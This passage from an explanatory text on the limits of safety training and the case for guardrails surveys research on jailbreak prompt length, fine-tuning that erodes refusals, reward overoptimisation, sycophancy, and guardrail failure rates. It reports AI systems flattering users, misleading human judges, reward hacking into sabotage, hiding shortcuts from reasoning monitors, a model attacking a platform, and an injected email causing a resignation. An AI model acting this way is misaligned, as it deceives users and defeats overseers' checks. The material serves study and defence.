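$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

If the prompt consists of $n$ sentences in the style of $P_-$, the logarithm of the second fraction averages at least $\beta n$, so the odds grow exponentially with the length of the prompt. For example, suppose the bad component starts with a weight of one in a billion and $\beta$ is 7.

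| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the bad component |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1 | about 1 in 900,000 |
| 2 | 0.12% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 4 | 99.9% |

Training that made the behaviour a thousand times rarer would force the attacker to add only one more sentence, because $\ln(1000)/7$ is about 1. In general, the theorem guarantees a successful prompt of this length:

$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

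The number $\epsilon$ sets how close the model's average behaviour must come to that of the bad component. A fixed system prompt increases the length of the necessary attack roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. Drawing many answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only the logarithm of the number of answers, divided by $\beta$, to the attack's length. In a conversation, the model's refusals resemble text from $P_+$, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them.

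### Do real models fit the assumptions?

The first assumption is easy to accept, since neither pretraining nor RLHF brings the probability of a harmful answer to exactly zero.

The other two are harder to check because nobody knows how to separate a real model into such components. As a stand-in, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to express disagreeable attitudes, then prompted the original model with sentences the copy had written. The original started to behave like the copy after about three sentences, close to the length they had estimated from the theory. Llama 2's default safety prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. A second test, with anti-immigration opinions, gave similar results.

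These experiments concern attitudes that a model can pick up from the tone of a text. They don't show that three sentences would get a current model to give correct instructions for a serious crime, which requires knowledge as well as willingness. Recovery training also works against the second assumption. If a model goes back to refusing after any amount of harmful text, no component of it keeps behaving badly. Training has not achieved this completely, but it can do more than reduce $\alpha$.

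The theorem also assumes that the attacker can write as long a prompt as needed. Wolf and colleagues note that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a well-trained model. Their proof covers only the model, not a guardrail that checks the prompt or the answer.

RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt. The paper offers this as a conjecture, based on its estimate of $\beta$, which was about five times higher for the RLHF-trained Llama 2 than for the pretrained one.

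### Fine-tuning on harmless data

An attacker who writes prompts has to work around safety training, but fine-tuning can undo it, even unintentionally. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 directly and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service. They used Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, and then tested the models on 330 harmful requests.

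| Share of requests with a seriously harmful answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The effect was much larger with openly harmful data. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20 and raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%.

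The 2023 paper suggested that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safety either because the model forgets its safety training or because the new training for helpfulness competes with it. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested whether models forget which requests are harmful. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

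Before fine-tuning, the researchers had fitted probes to the models' internal computations to separate harmful from harmless requests. They then applied the same probes to the 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. A few tokens later, just before the answer begins, the computations for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless ones, and they had moved further in models that complied more. The fine-tuned models still recognised harmful requests but refused them less often. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes the same fault as damage to the route from recognition to refusal, and argues that this also explains why refusals can be restored.

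The type of fine-tuning data strongly affected whether models kept refusing harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B answered a request for help with robbing a bank after fine-tuning on 1,600 Alpaca examples, but still refused after the same amount of training on maths problems. Fine-tuning on maths problems and medical exam questions left refusals nearly intact in all but one of Cao and colleagues' models. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning on the same collection of maths problems, so a deployer can't assume that narrow data is safe. The paper's method, which protects the internal structure behind refusals during fine-tuning, preserved safety much better.

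### When the developer sells fine-tuning

If the developer of a closed-source model sells fine-tuning, a deployer can change the weights indirectly by uploading training data. The developer still runs the training and keeps the weights, so it can add protections that nobody could impose on a downloaded model.

A provider can check fine-tuning data before training, but this catches only harm that is visible in the examples. In 2023, OpenAI's checks did not stop any of Qi and colleagues' harmful datasets. GPT-4, used as a judge, recognized all 100 openly harmful examples in one dataset, but it missed a set of ten that contained nothing overtly harmful and did almost as much damage. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports that ordinary, harmless examples that weaken safety also usually pass the filters.

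The developer can also mix safety examples into the customer's data. Adding 500 of these to the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%. Adding 1,000 gave a rate of 22.1%, no better than adding 500.

A third option is to restrict how far training can change the opening of an answer. In their 2024 work on shallow alignment, Qi and colleagues multiply the training signal at each token by a weight:

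$$w_t = 2\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

The weight starts at 1 and falls as the new model makes the token more probable than the original did. The constant $\beta_t$ controls how quickly it falls. For the second to fifth tokens, the researchers set it to 2, so the weight falls to 0.4 when a token's probability doubles. After the fifth token, they set it to 0.1, so the same doubling only lowers the weight to 0.97.

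Fine-tuning Llama 2 to summarize conversations raised attack success from 1.5% to 23.4% with the ordinary method, but only to 3.2% with the restricted method. The restricted method's summaries were almost as good, scoring 50.1 against 51.7 for the ordinary method. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, attack success was 88.9% with the ordinary method and 4.6% with the restricted one. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes that other researchers have since found training data that gets past defences of this kind, which protect only the first words of a response.

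*LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) reports that three closed-source commercial models lost much of their safety when fine-tuned through their providers' own services, despite content moderation. A developer that sells fine-tuning therefore has to test each customized model again, because the original model's test results no longer apply.

A guardrail that runs as a separate model does not change when a customer fine-tunes the assistant. A probe on the assistant's internal computations is less secure, and its accuracy depends on where it reads them. In Cao and colleagues' weakened models, the original probe missed at most 3% of harmful requests when it read the end of the request, but typically missed 39% when it read the point just before the answer.

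### Which parts of training matter

Li and colleagues found no general relationship between size and safety in their 32 open-weight models, and in most families the larger versions were more vulnerable. Later training mattered more than size. After DeepSeek trained Llama 3.1 70B on R1's reasoning, one attack's success rate rose from 7.9% to 58.6%. The training method also matters. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) used matched training data to compare DPO with methods that adjust a model's internal computations. DPO controlled harmful answers best, but its protection could weaken after harmless fine-tuning.

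Even a developer's own training for helpfulness can make a model refuse less often. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, trained versions of a small model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. One version got ordinary web text, and another got harmful scenarios with unsafe drafts and critiques of them. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the two refused about equally often. DPO on general preference data then lowered the refusal rate by 32 percentage points in the version trained on web text and by 24 in the other. Testing refusals before DPO would not have revealed this difference. The benefit almost disappeared when the safety text made up only a tiny share of pretraining, so a developer of a large model would probably need far more of it.

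How well safety training holds up also depends partly on chance. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) made two versions of each of 75 small pretrained models, using the same safety training but with the examples in a different order. The pretraining data accounted for about 49% of the variation in how often the 150 models failed, the particular pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety training examples for 19%, though these estimates had wide ranges of uncertainty.

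Which jailbreaks worked depended mostly on the pretraining run. Two models from the same run had almost identical weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.98 across more than 3,200 prompts. The correlation was 0.81 for models from two runs that used the same data and differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data. In only 27% of these pairs was the same jailbreak template the most effective for both models. Even so, the prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another run. If larger models behave the same way, a developer has to search each newly pretrained model for weaknesses again, even when it reuses the same data and safety training.

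## When the feedback rewards the wrong behaviour

Training can also go wrong when nobody attacks the model. Suppose a customer tells the supermarket's assistant, "I'm fairly sure bleach and vinegar are safe together." The mixture gives off chlorine gas. If raters tended to prefer answers that agreed with the user, the reward model may score agreeing with the customer above correcting them, and RLHF will then make the dangerous answer more likely. The training algorithm works properly, but the scores it uses are wrong.

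In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divide such faults into problems with the human feedback, the reward model and the optimized model. They call a problem tractable if better methods could deal with it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. Developers have to deal with fundamental problems by avoiding RLHF or compensating with other safety measures.

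### Faults in each part of the process

Some problems with human feedback can be addressed, such as careless mistakes by raters who earn a fixed amount per answer. Others remain however careful the raters are. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checked a model's summaries without a time limit and still missed more than half of the critical errors. Raters may also be unable to see what matters. In an experiment with a robotic hand, people judged flat images of the scene, and the hand learned to move between the camera and the object instead of towards the object.

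Comparisons also lose information. Casper and colleagues imagine an action A that raters always value at 1, and an action B that they value at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest, when they overlook its benefit. The raters prefer A 60% of the time, although their ratings of B average 4. Comparisons can hide danger in the same way, because a style of answer that is slightly better nine times in ten and disastrous the tenth time wins 90% of its comparisons. Meta's four-step scale for the strength of a preference keeps some of the information that a simple comparison loses.

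A reward model has to use a single score to represent people who disagree, so it favours the majority's preference. It can also learn the wrong lesson from correct labels. If the confident answers in its training data are usually the correct ones, it may learn to reward confidence.

Even with perfect scores, a model may behave badly, because it may learn a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it later.

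### Measured reward and true quality

Faults in a reward model matter more the harder a developer optimizes against it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-weight reward model from the InstructGPT work as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then trained a language model to score highly with a small reward model and used the large one to check how good the language model's answers were.

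At first, both scores rose. Later, the true score peaked and fell while the measured score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed this curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

Here $d$ is the distance that training has moved the model from its starting point, where the true score is set to zero. The constant $a$ describes the gain from optimization, and $b$ describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. The slope of the curve, $a - b - b\ln d$, reaches zero at $d^* = e^{a/b-1}$, where the true score peaks at $b\,d^*$.

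The table uses invented values, $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$. It assumes that the measured score rises in proportion to $d$, which is roughly what Gao and colleagues observed once training had moved the model far enough.

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.4 | 1.29 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 4.4 | 1.48 |
| 12 | 144 | 7.2 | 1.24 |
| 20 | 400 | 12.0 | 0.02 |

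A developer who watched only the measured score would see steady progress up to the last row, even though the model at that point is hardly better than it was before training.

Larger reward models delayed the decline. In the experiments, $a$ was about the same for reward models of all sizes, and $b$ changed smoothly with size. Lowering $b$ in the example from 0.2 to 0.18 moves the peak from a distance of 7.4 to 10.3 and raises the best true score from 1.48 to 1.86. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of the amount of data.

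The problem doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues also had an unchanged language model write $n$ answers and kept the one with the highest measured score. The true score then followed $d(a - bd)$, which peaks at $d = a/(2b)$. They chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO. That study used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for true quality.

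A KL penalty is meant to prevent over-optimization by discouraging the model from moving far from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had an effect similar to stopping training earlier. It didn't improve the true score the model reached at a given distance from that starting point, though they suspect this result depends on the training settings. Developers therefore still need a separate measure of quality to decide when to stop training.

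As a model is over-optimized, the gap between the reward model's scores and fresh human ratings grows. In extreme cases, the model writes nonsense, which Casper and colleagues say often happened in early work without a KL penalty. A filter on harmful content would let the nonsense through, and could help only if the reward model's errors happened to favour recognizably harmful text.

### Agreeing with the user

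Gao and colleagues' labels were perfectly consistent because a model produced them, but human raters have biases, including a preference for answers that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy, which means seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as at the expense of the truth. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. The assistants also praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it.

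To find out whether human feedback encourages this, the researchers analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors, but raters were also more likely to choose a truthful answer, and no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points.

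The researchers also collected 266 common misconceptions and tested the reward model Anthropic had used for Claude 2 on them. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowd workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize.

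Testers can reveal sycophancy by asking the same question with and without a stated opinion and comparing the answers. A harmful-content filter can't make this comparison because it checks only one version. If the supermarket's assistant agreed with a user that bleach and vinegar are safe to mix, its answer would look like ordinary cleaning advice, and the filter would miss it unless it could detect the chemical error.

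### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company recognized this as a safety concern, particularly for users' mental health.

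The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably made this worse, since people sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

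The tests before release didn't stop the update. Its results on standard evaluations were generally good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The users' approval is weak evidence, because a sycophantic model is likely to please the people who rate it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the user data. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

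A filter on harmful content has the same blind spot. It might flag an answer that encouraged self-harm, but not one that praised a foolish decision to quit a job. OpenAI first changed the system prompt late on the Sunday, which reduced much of the effect. It then restored the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even when user tests look good.

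### How much of this comes from RLHF?

Newer research suggests that human feedback is only part of the cause. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training increased it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The supervised fine-tuning data were about as sycophantic per example as the preference data and contained 7 to 43 times as many examples.

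Despite these results, RLHF may have caused some of the sycophancy indirectly, because much of the fine-tuning data came from larger models that had themselves been through preference training. Training after the preference stage can also add to sycophancy. In one of the three models, subsequent reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers raised agreement with users' opinions by 11.7 points.

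The answer also depends on what researchers count as sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 versions of open models. Every pretrained model already gave some weight to a claim in the prompt, and more if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. The pretrained models largely lacked the tendency to give up a correct answer when the user objected, but all the versions with further training had it. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind reports that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, but warns against applying this finding to other model families.

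The preference data also reward agreement less uniformly than the early work might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but that ties were common and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Sharma and colleagues originally claimed only that human preferences are one of several causes of sycophancy. They also note that reinforcement learning did not remove sycophancy from Claude 2, as it should have if the reward model had strongly discouraged it.

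### Wrong answers that convince the judges

Sycophancy exploits raters' liking for agreement, but a model can also exploit the limits of what they can check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long texts and another to write programs, then paid people to judge the results. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. The judges didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

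After RLHF, the judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs, but the share of correct outputs barely rose. The table shows how often the judges accepted an incorrect output as correct.

| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
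| Programs, two simple automatic tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The question-answering model had learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to make up more convincing evidence, including statistics. The other model produced programs that were harder to read but passed the few tests the judges wrote. One such program passed all of a judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. Before RLHF, the model's program for the same problem was also incorrect, but it was easier to read and passed 58.3%.

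The judges spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF than on earlier ones, yet most of them made more errors, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When the researchers rewarded the models for true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled the judges far less when their answers were wrong, which suggests that the faulty reward was the cause. The experiment used models with about 7 billion weights and judges under time pressure, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. The programming reward also came from tests chosen to imitate human checks rather than from human ratings.

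Detecting this failure requires comparing the judges' verdicts with answers known to be correct, which developers often don't have. A filter on harmful content wouldn't catch it, because a bad argument about a passage of text isn't harmful in itself. In earlier research, a more specialized detector, which probes a model's internal computations, almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it. When Wen and colleagues adapted the method to their own model, it did little better than guessing.

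### Misbehaviour that safety training leaves behind

Models that write code are often rewarded for passing automatic tests. Sometimes a model can pass the tests without doing the task, for example by changing a test. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the developer wanted.

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. The company's researchers gave a pretrained model information about reward hacking and then trained it on a selection of Anthropic's real coding tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not directly rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and attempted sabotage when working as a coding agent.

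The researchers then gave the model RLHF safety training with ordinary chat prompts. Afterwards, it behaved well in tests that resembled chats but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. This result also fits Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalization, although here no user had to disguise a request.

Each of three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, using more varied prompts in the safety training, or telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. With the third remedy, the model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to wider misbehaviour. The experiment shows that reward hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not how often it does, because the researchers had given the model knowledge of the tricks.

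A developer who tests only conversations would conclude that the safety training had succeeded. Tests that resemble the model's actual work reveal the fault, unless the model recognizes them as tests and behaves differently. A filter on harmful content could catch open cooperation with a malicious user, but it might miss sabotage, which may consist of a few lines of ordinary-looking code. A monitor of the model's actions, like the one used with GPT-6 Astra, has a better chance of noticing sabotage.

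### When a penalty changes only what the model writes

A developer may want to penalize a model for mentioning in its reasoning that it is about to take a shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident, because a penalty meant for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

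The penalty made the reasoning a worse guide to the model's behaviour. A monitor that checked only the reasoning for shortcuts would have reported a large improvement. Google cites this run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

To detect unmentioned shortcuts, a developer has to compare what the model did with what it wrote. A filter on harmful content wouldn't help, because neither the reasoning nor the finished work needs to contain anything harmful.

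### Controls on reinforcement learning in 2026

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI, while trying to complete a task. OpenAI responded in August with *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it made its research environments more secure and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, so that it could find problems before a model was finished.

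*OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that OpenAI also added controls during reinforcement learning to discourage reward hacking, deception and attempts to bypass safeguards. Its new monitoring system uses classifiers to flag suspicious activity for automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, actions and tool use. The system is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Because it examines actions as well as text, it could detect cheating that a content filter would miss. The training controls could still backfire if they penalize a model's written reasoning, as the penalty in Google's training run did.

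## Deciding whether training is enough for a closed-source model

Safety training fails in known ways, but a developer could respond to each failure with more training. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* argues that this isn't enough. Dong and colleagues give their reasons in two separate passages, which together form this argument:

1. Large models are too complex for the older white-box remedies, which changed a model's architecture or training.
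2. People who have to secure a closed-source model often can't reach its weights.
3. Retraining a model against each new attack costs too much.
4. Retraining can damage the model's other abilities.
5. Attackers keep changing their methods.

Closed-source models therefore also need black-box checks, which examine only inputs and outputs, and this conclusion has held up better than its premises.

### Complexity and access

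Developers can use RLHF to retrain even the largest models, but these models are too complex for them to verify the result. Nobody can inspect billions of weights and work out how the model will answer every prompt. This is a good reason for a second check, but it applies to any large model, open or closed.

Dong and colleagues cite two toxicity studies, one by Gehman and colleagues and one by Welbl and colleagues, as early examples of the move to guardrails. Both teams had access to the weights of models they tested, and Welbl's team found that filtering the output worked better than filtering the training data. Filters were therefore useful even to people who could change the model.

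Lack of access to the model is an obstacle for deployers. Even if the developer sells fine-tuning, a deployer such as the supermarket doesn't control the training, and models don't follow system prompts reliably enough to enforce an important rule. For a deployer, this lack of access is almost enough on its own to show that guardrails are needed.

Developers of a closed-source model have its weights, which outside attackers don't. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this kind of access as an advantage over those attackers. Atlas is a browser with an assistant that can click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train another model to attack this assistant. The attacking model can test a planted instruction in a simulator and read the assistant's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders. In one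 successful attack, a user asked the assistant for an out-of-office reply, but it read a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

OpenAI trained the assistant against attacks found this way and released the new version to all Atlas users. The same update strengthened the safeguards around the model, so OpenAI didn't rely on training alone even though it had full access to it.

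### Does retraining make a model forget?

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a neural network trains on new data. Dong and colleagues write that this forgetting makes protective training ineffective for large language models. The only study they cite as evidence found that one kind of protective training was ineffective, but it didn't measure forgetting.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on the ordinary instructions in the Alpaca dataset. In two further runs, about a fifth of the examples were harmful prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming, each paired with a refusal. They then tested the models on harmful requests with and without computer-optimized attack text.

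| Fine-tuning | Attack success, plain request | Attack success, optimized text | Win rate on a general test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions only | 95% | 96% | 48.5% |
| With refusals from the start | 94% | 96% | 45.0% |
| With refusals added afterwards | 89% | 95% | 47.4% |

The refusals hardly helped against the attack. Jain and colleagues suggest this was because the training included no optimized attacks. Producing just one could take hours on several graphics processors. General quality fell by 1.1 to 3.5 points, but a single score can't show which abilities the model lost.

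Another variant did ruin the model by training it both towards refusals and away from the harmful answers in the data. The model then responded to most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm", and reducing the share of harmful prompts didn't fix this. This shows that crude retraining can ruin a small model, but it is weak evidence about the methods developers use now.

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) measured forgetting directly in seven open-weight models with up to 80 billion weights, after further training on general data mixed with legal or medical data. After legal training, the largest Qwen model's score on a standard knowledge test rose by 0.4%, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. A developer who checked only the knowledge test would have missed the drop. Supervised fine-tuning on instructions caused the most forgetting. DPO caused less and could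 restore some of the lost abilities, but no remedy worked in every case.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, 2025) counted the questions that models answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. Models that already followed instructions forgot little after a small amount of further training, which is probably the closest case to a safety fix. With more data, the results were mixed.

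The training method also affects how much a model forgets. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning when both reached similar performance on a new task. The amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the new model and the original, measured on the new task. Google took a related precaution when it trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore planted instructions, keeping the answers used for supervised fine-tuning as close as possible to what the model would have written anyway (*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025).

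Researchers are still finding ways to reduce the forgetting that retraining causes. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports that ordinary further training lowered the scores of a model with 6.9 billion weights by 3.21 points across five tasks, while a small change to the training procedure reduced the loss to 0.52 points. Developers therefore have to measure forgetting after each update, but they can often limit it, so retraining can still be useful.

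A customer's fine-tuning can also make a model forget to refuse harmful requests. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes safety training designed to withstand fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, models trained this way refused more harmful requests than models trained with a standard method, and they learned the new data about as well.

### How quickly can a developer respond?

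Dong and colleagues noticed that some known jailbreaks had stopped working, possibly because developers had updated their models. They also cite a study in which ChatGPT's answers to sensitive questions shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140 between March and June 2023. They discuss guardrails as a possible cause, but also cite Narayanan and Kapoor, who thought fine-tuning was a more likely cause of changes in GPT-4's behaviour. Outsiders couldn't easily tell whether guardrails or fine-tuning was responsible.

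The best public figures for filters come from Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). It covers protections for models that might help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic says it can often fix a weakness within 1 to 10 days by adjusting its classifiers. Creating a new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it one to two hours, but deploying it can take days. If an attack exposes a more fundamental weakness, the company may need new defences, which take weeks to months.

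Anthropic tested the quick method on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming. It took the older half, had a language model write variations on the attacks, and trained a classifier on them. The attack success rate on the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. But the newer attacks came from the same red-teaming exercise, so this doesn't show how the classifier would handle an entirely new kind of attack.

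Comparable figures for retraining are scarce. OpenAI doesn't say how long a round of retraining takes for Atlas. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and two successors by November, which suggests two or three months between versions. That interval is probably longer than a safety fix needs, because new versions also bring other improvements. Restoring an old version can be much faster, and OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update in about a day. But this helps only if the old version doesn't have the same weakness.

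A simple calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose a new universal jailbreak becomes public $G$ days after the developer fixed the last one, and each fix takes $T$ days. Attackers then have a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

$$\frac{T}{G+T}$$

With an invented gap of 50 days between a fix and the next jailbreak, the shares are as follows.

| Time to fix | Share of time with a working jailbreak |
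|---|---|
| 5 days | 9% |
| 10 days | 17% |
| 60 days | 55% |

Anthropic expects such jailbreaks to be available on at most 10% to 20% of days. A developer that needed 60 days to fix each one could meet this standard only if at least 240 to 540 days passed between each fix and the next jailbreak.

The premises about cost and changing attacks therefore support guardrails, but less strongly than Dong and colleagues suggest. Developers can afford to retrain models repeatedly, but they probably can't retrain them as quickly as they can adjust a filter. Every change to the weights also requires new tests of the model's other abilities.

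### A guardrail is a trained model too

Most guardrails are built on classifiers, which attackers can also fool. Jain and colleagues note that attackers had so far defeated detectors for manipulated images, even without seeing the detectors' weights. They also cite a theoretical result by Tramèr that a strong detector should be about as hard to build as a robust model. If so, a developer who can't make the model robust is unlikely to make the guardrail robust either.

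The launch of Fable 5 gives some support to this objection. Claims Journal (2026) reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to get around its guardrails without finding a universal jailbreak. Two days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details, but the company understood the concern to be a method of bypassing the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the company suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time.

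The method came from researchers at Amazon, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). It got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide code that exploited one. Anthropic said this revealed no abilities unique to its Mythos models. A bypass for some tasks isn't a universal jailbreak, so the earlier testers may have been right. But their 1,000 hours of testing hadn't ruled out a failure that would lead a government to act.

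Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that Anthropic responded with a new version of Fable 5 that had an improved safety classifier. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The 19 days don't measure how long the fix took, because the date also depended on when the government lifted its restrictions.

If attackers can beat either safeguard, a developer might reasonably ask why two are better than one. The answer depends on whether the same attacks beat both:

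$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{model fails}) \times P(\text{guardrail fails}\mid \text{model fails})$$

Suppose 10% of attacks beat the model and the guardrail misses 5% of all attacks. If these failures are independent, 0.5% of attacks beat both. If the guardrail misses 40% of the attacks that beat the model, 4% of attacks beat both, although the guardrail's overall miss rate could still be 5%. A developer therefore has to test a guardrail on attacks that already work against the model. Tramèr's result concerns a detector that must be strong on its own, while a guardrail can be useful even if it catches only some of the attacks that beat the model.

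### The stronger argument for developers

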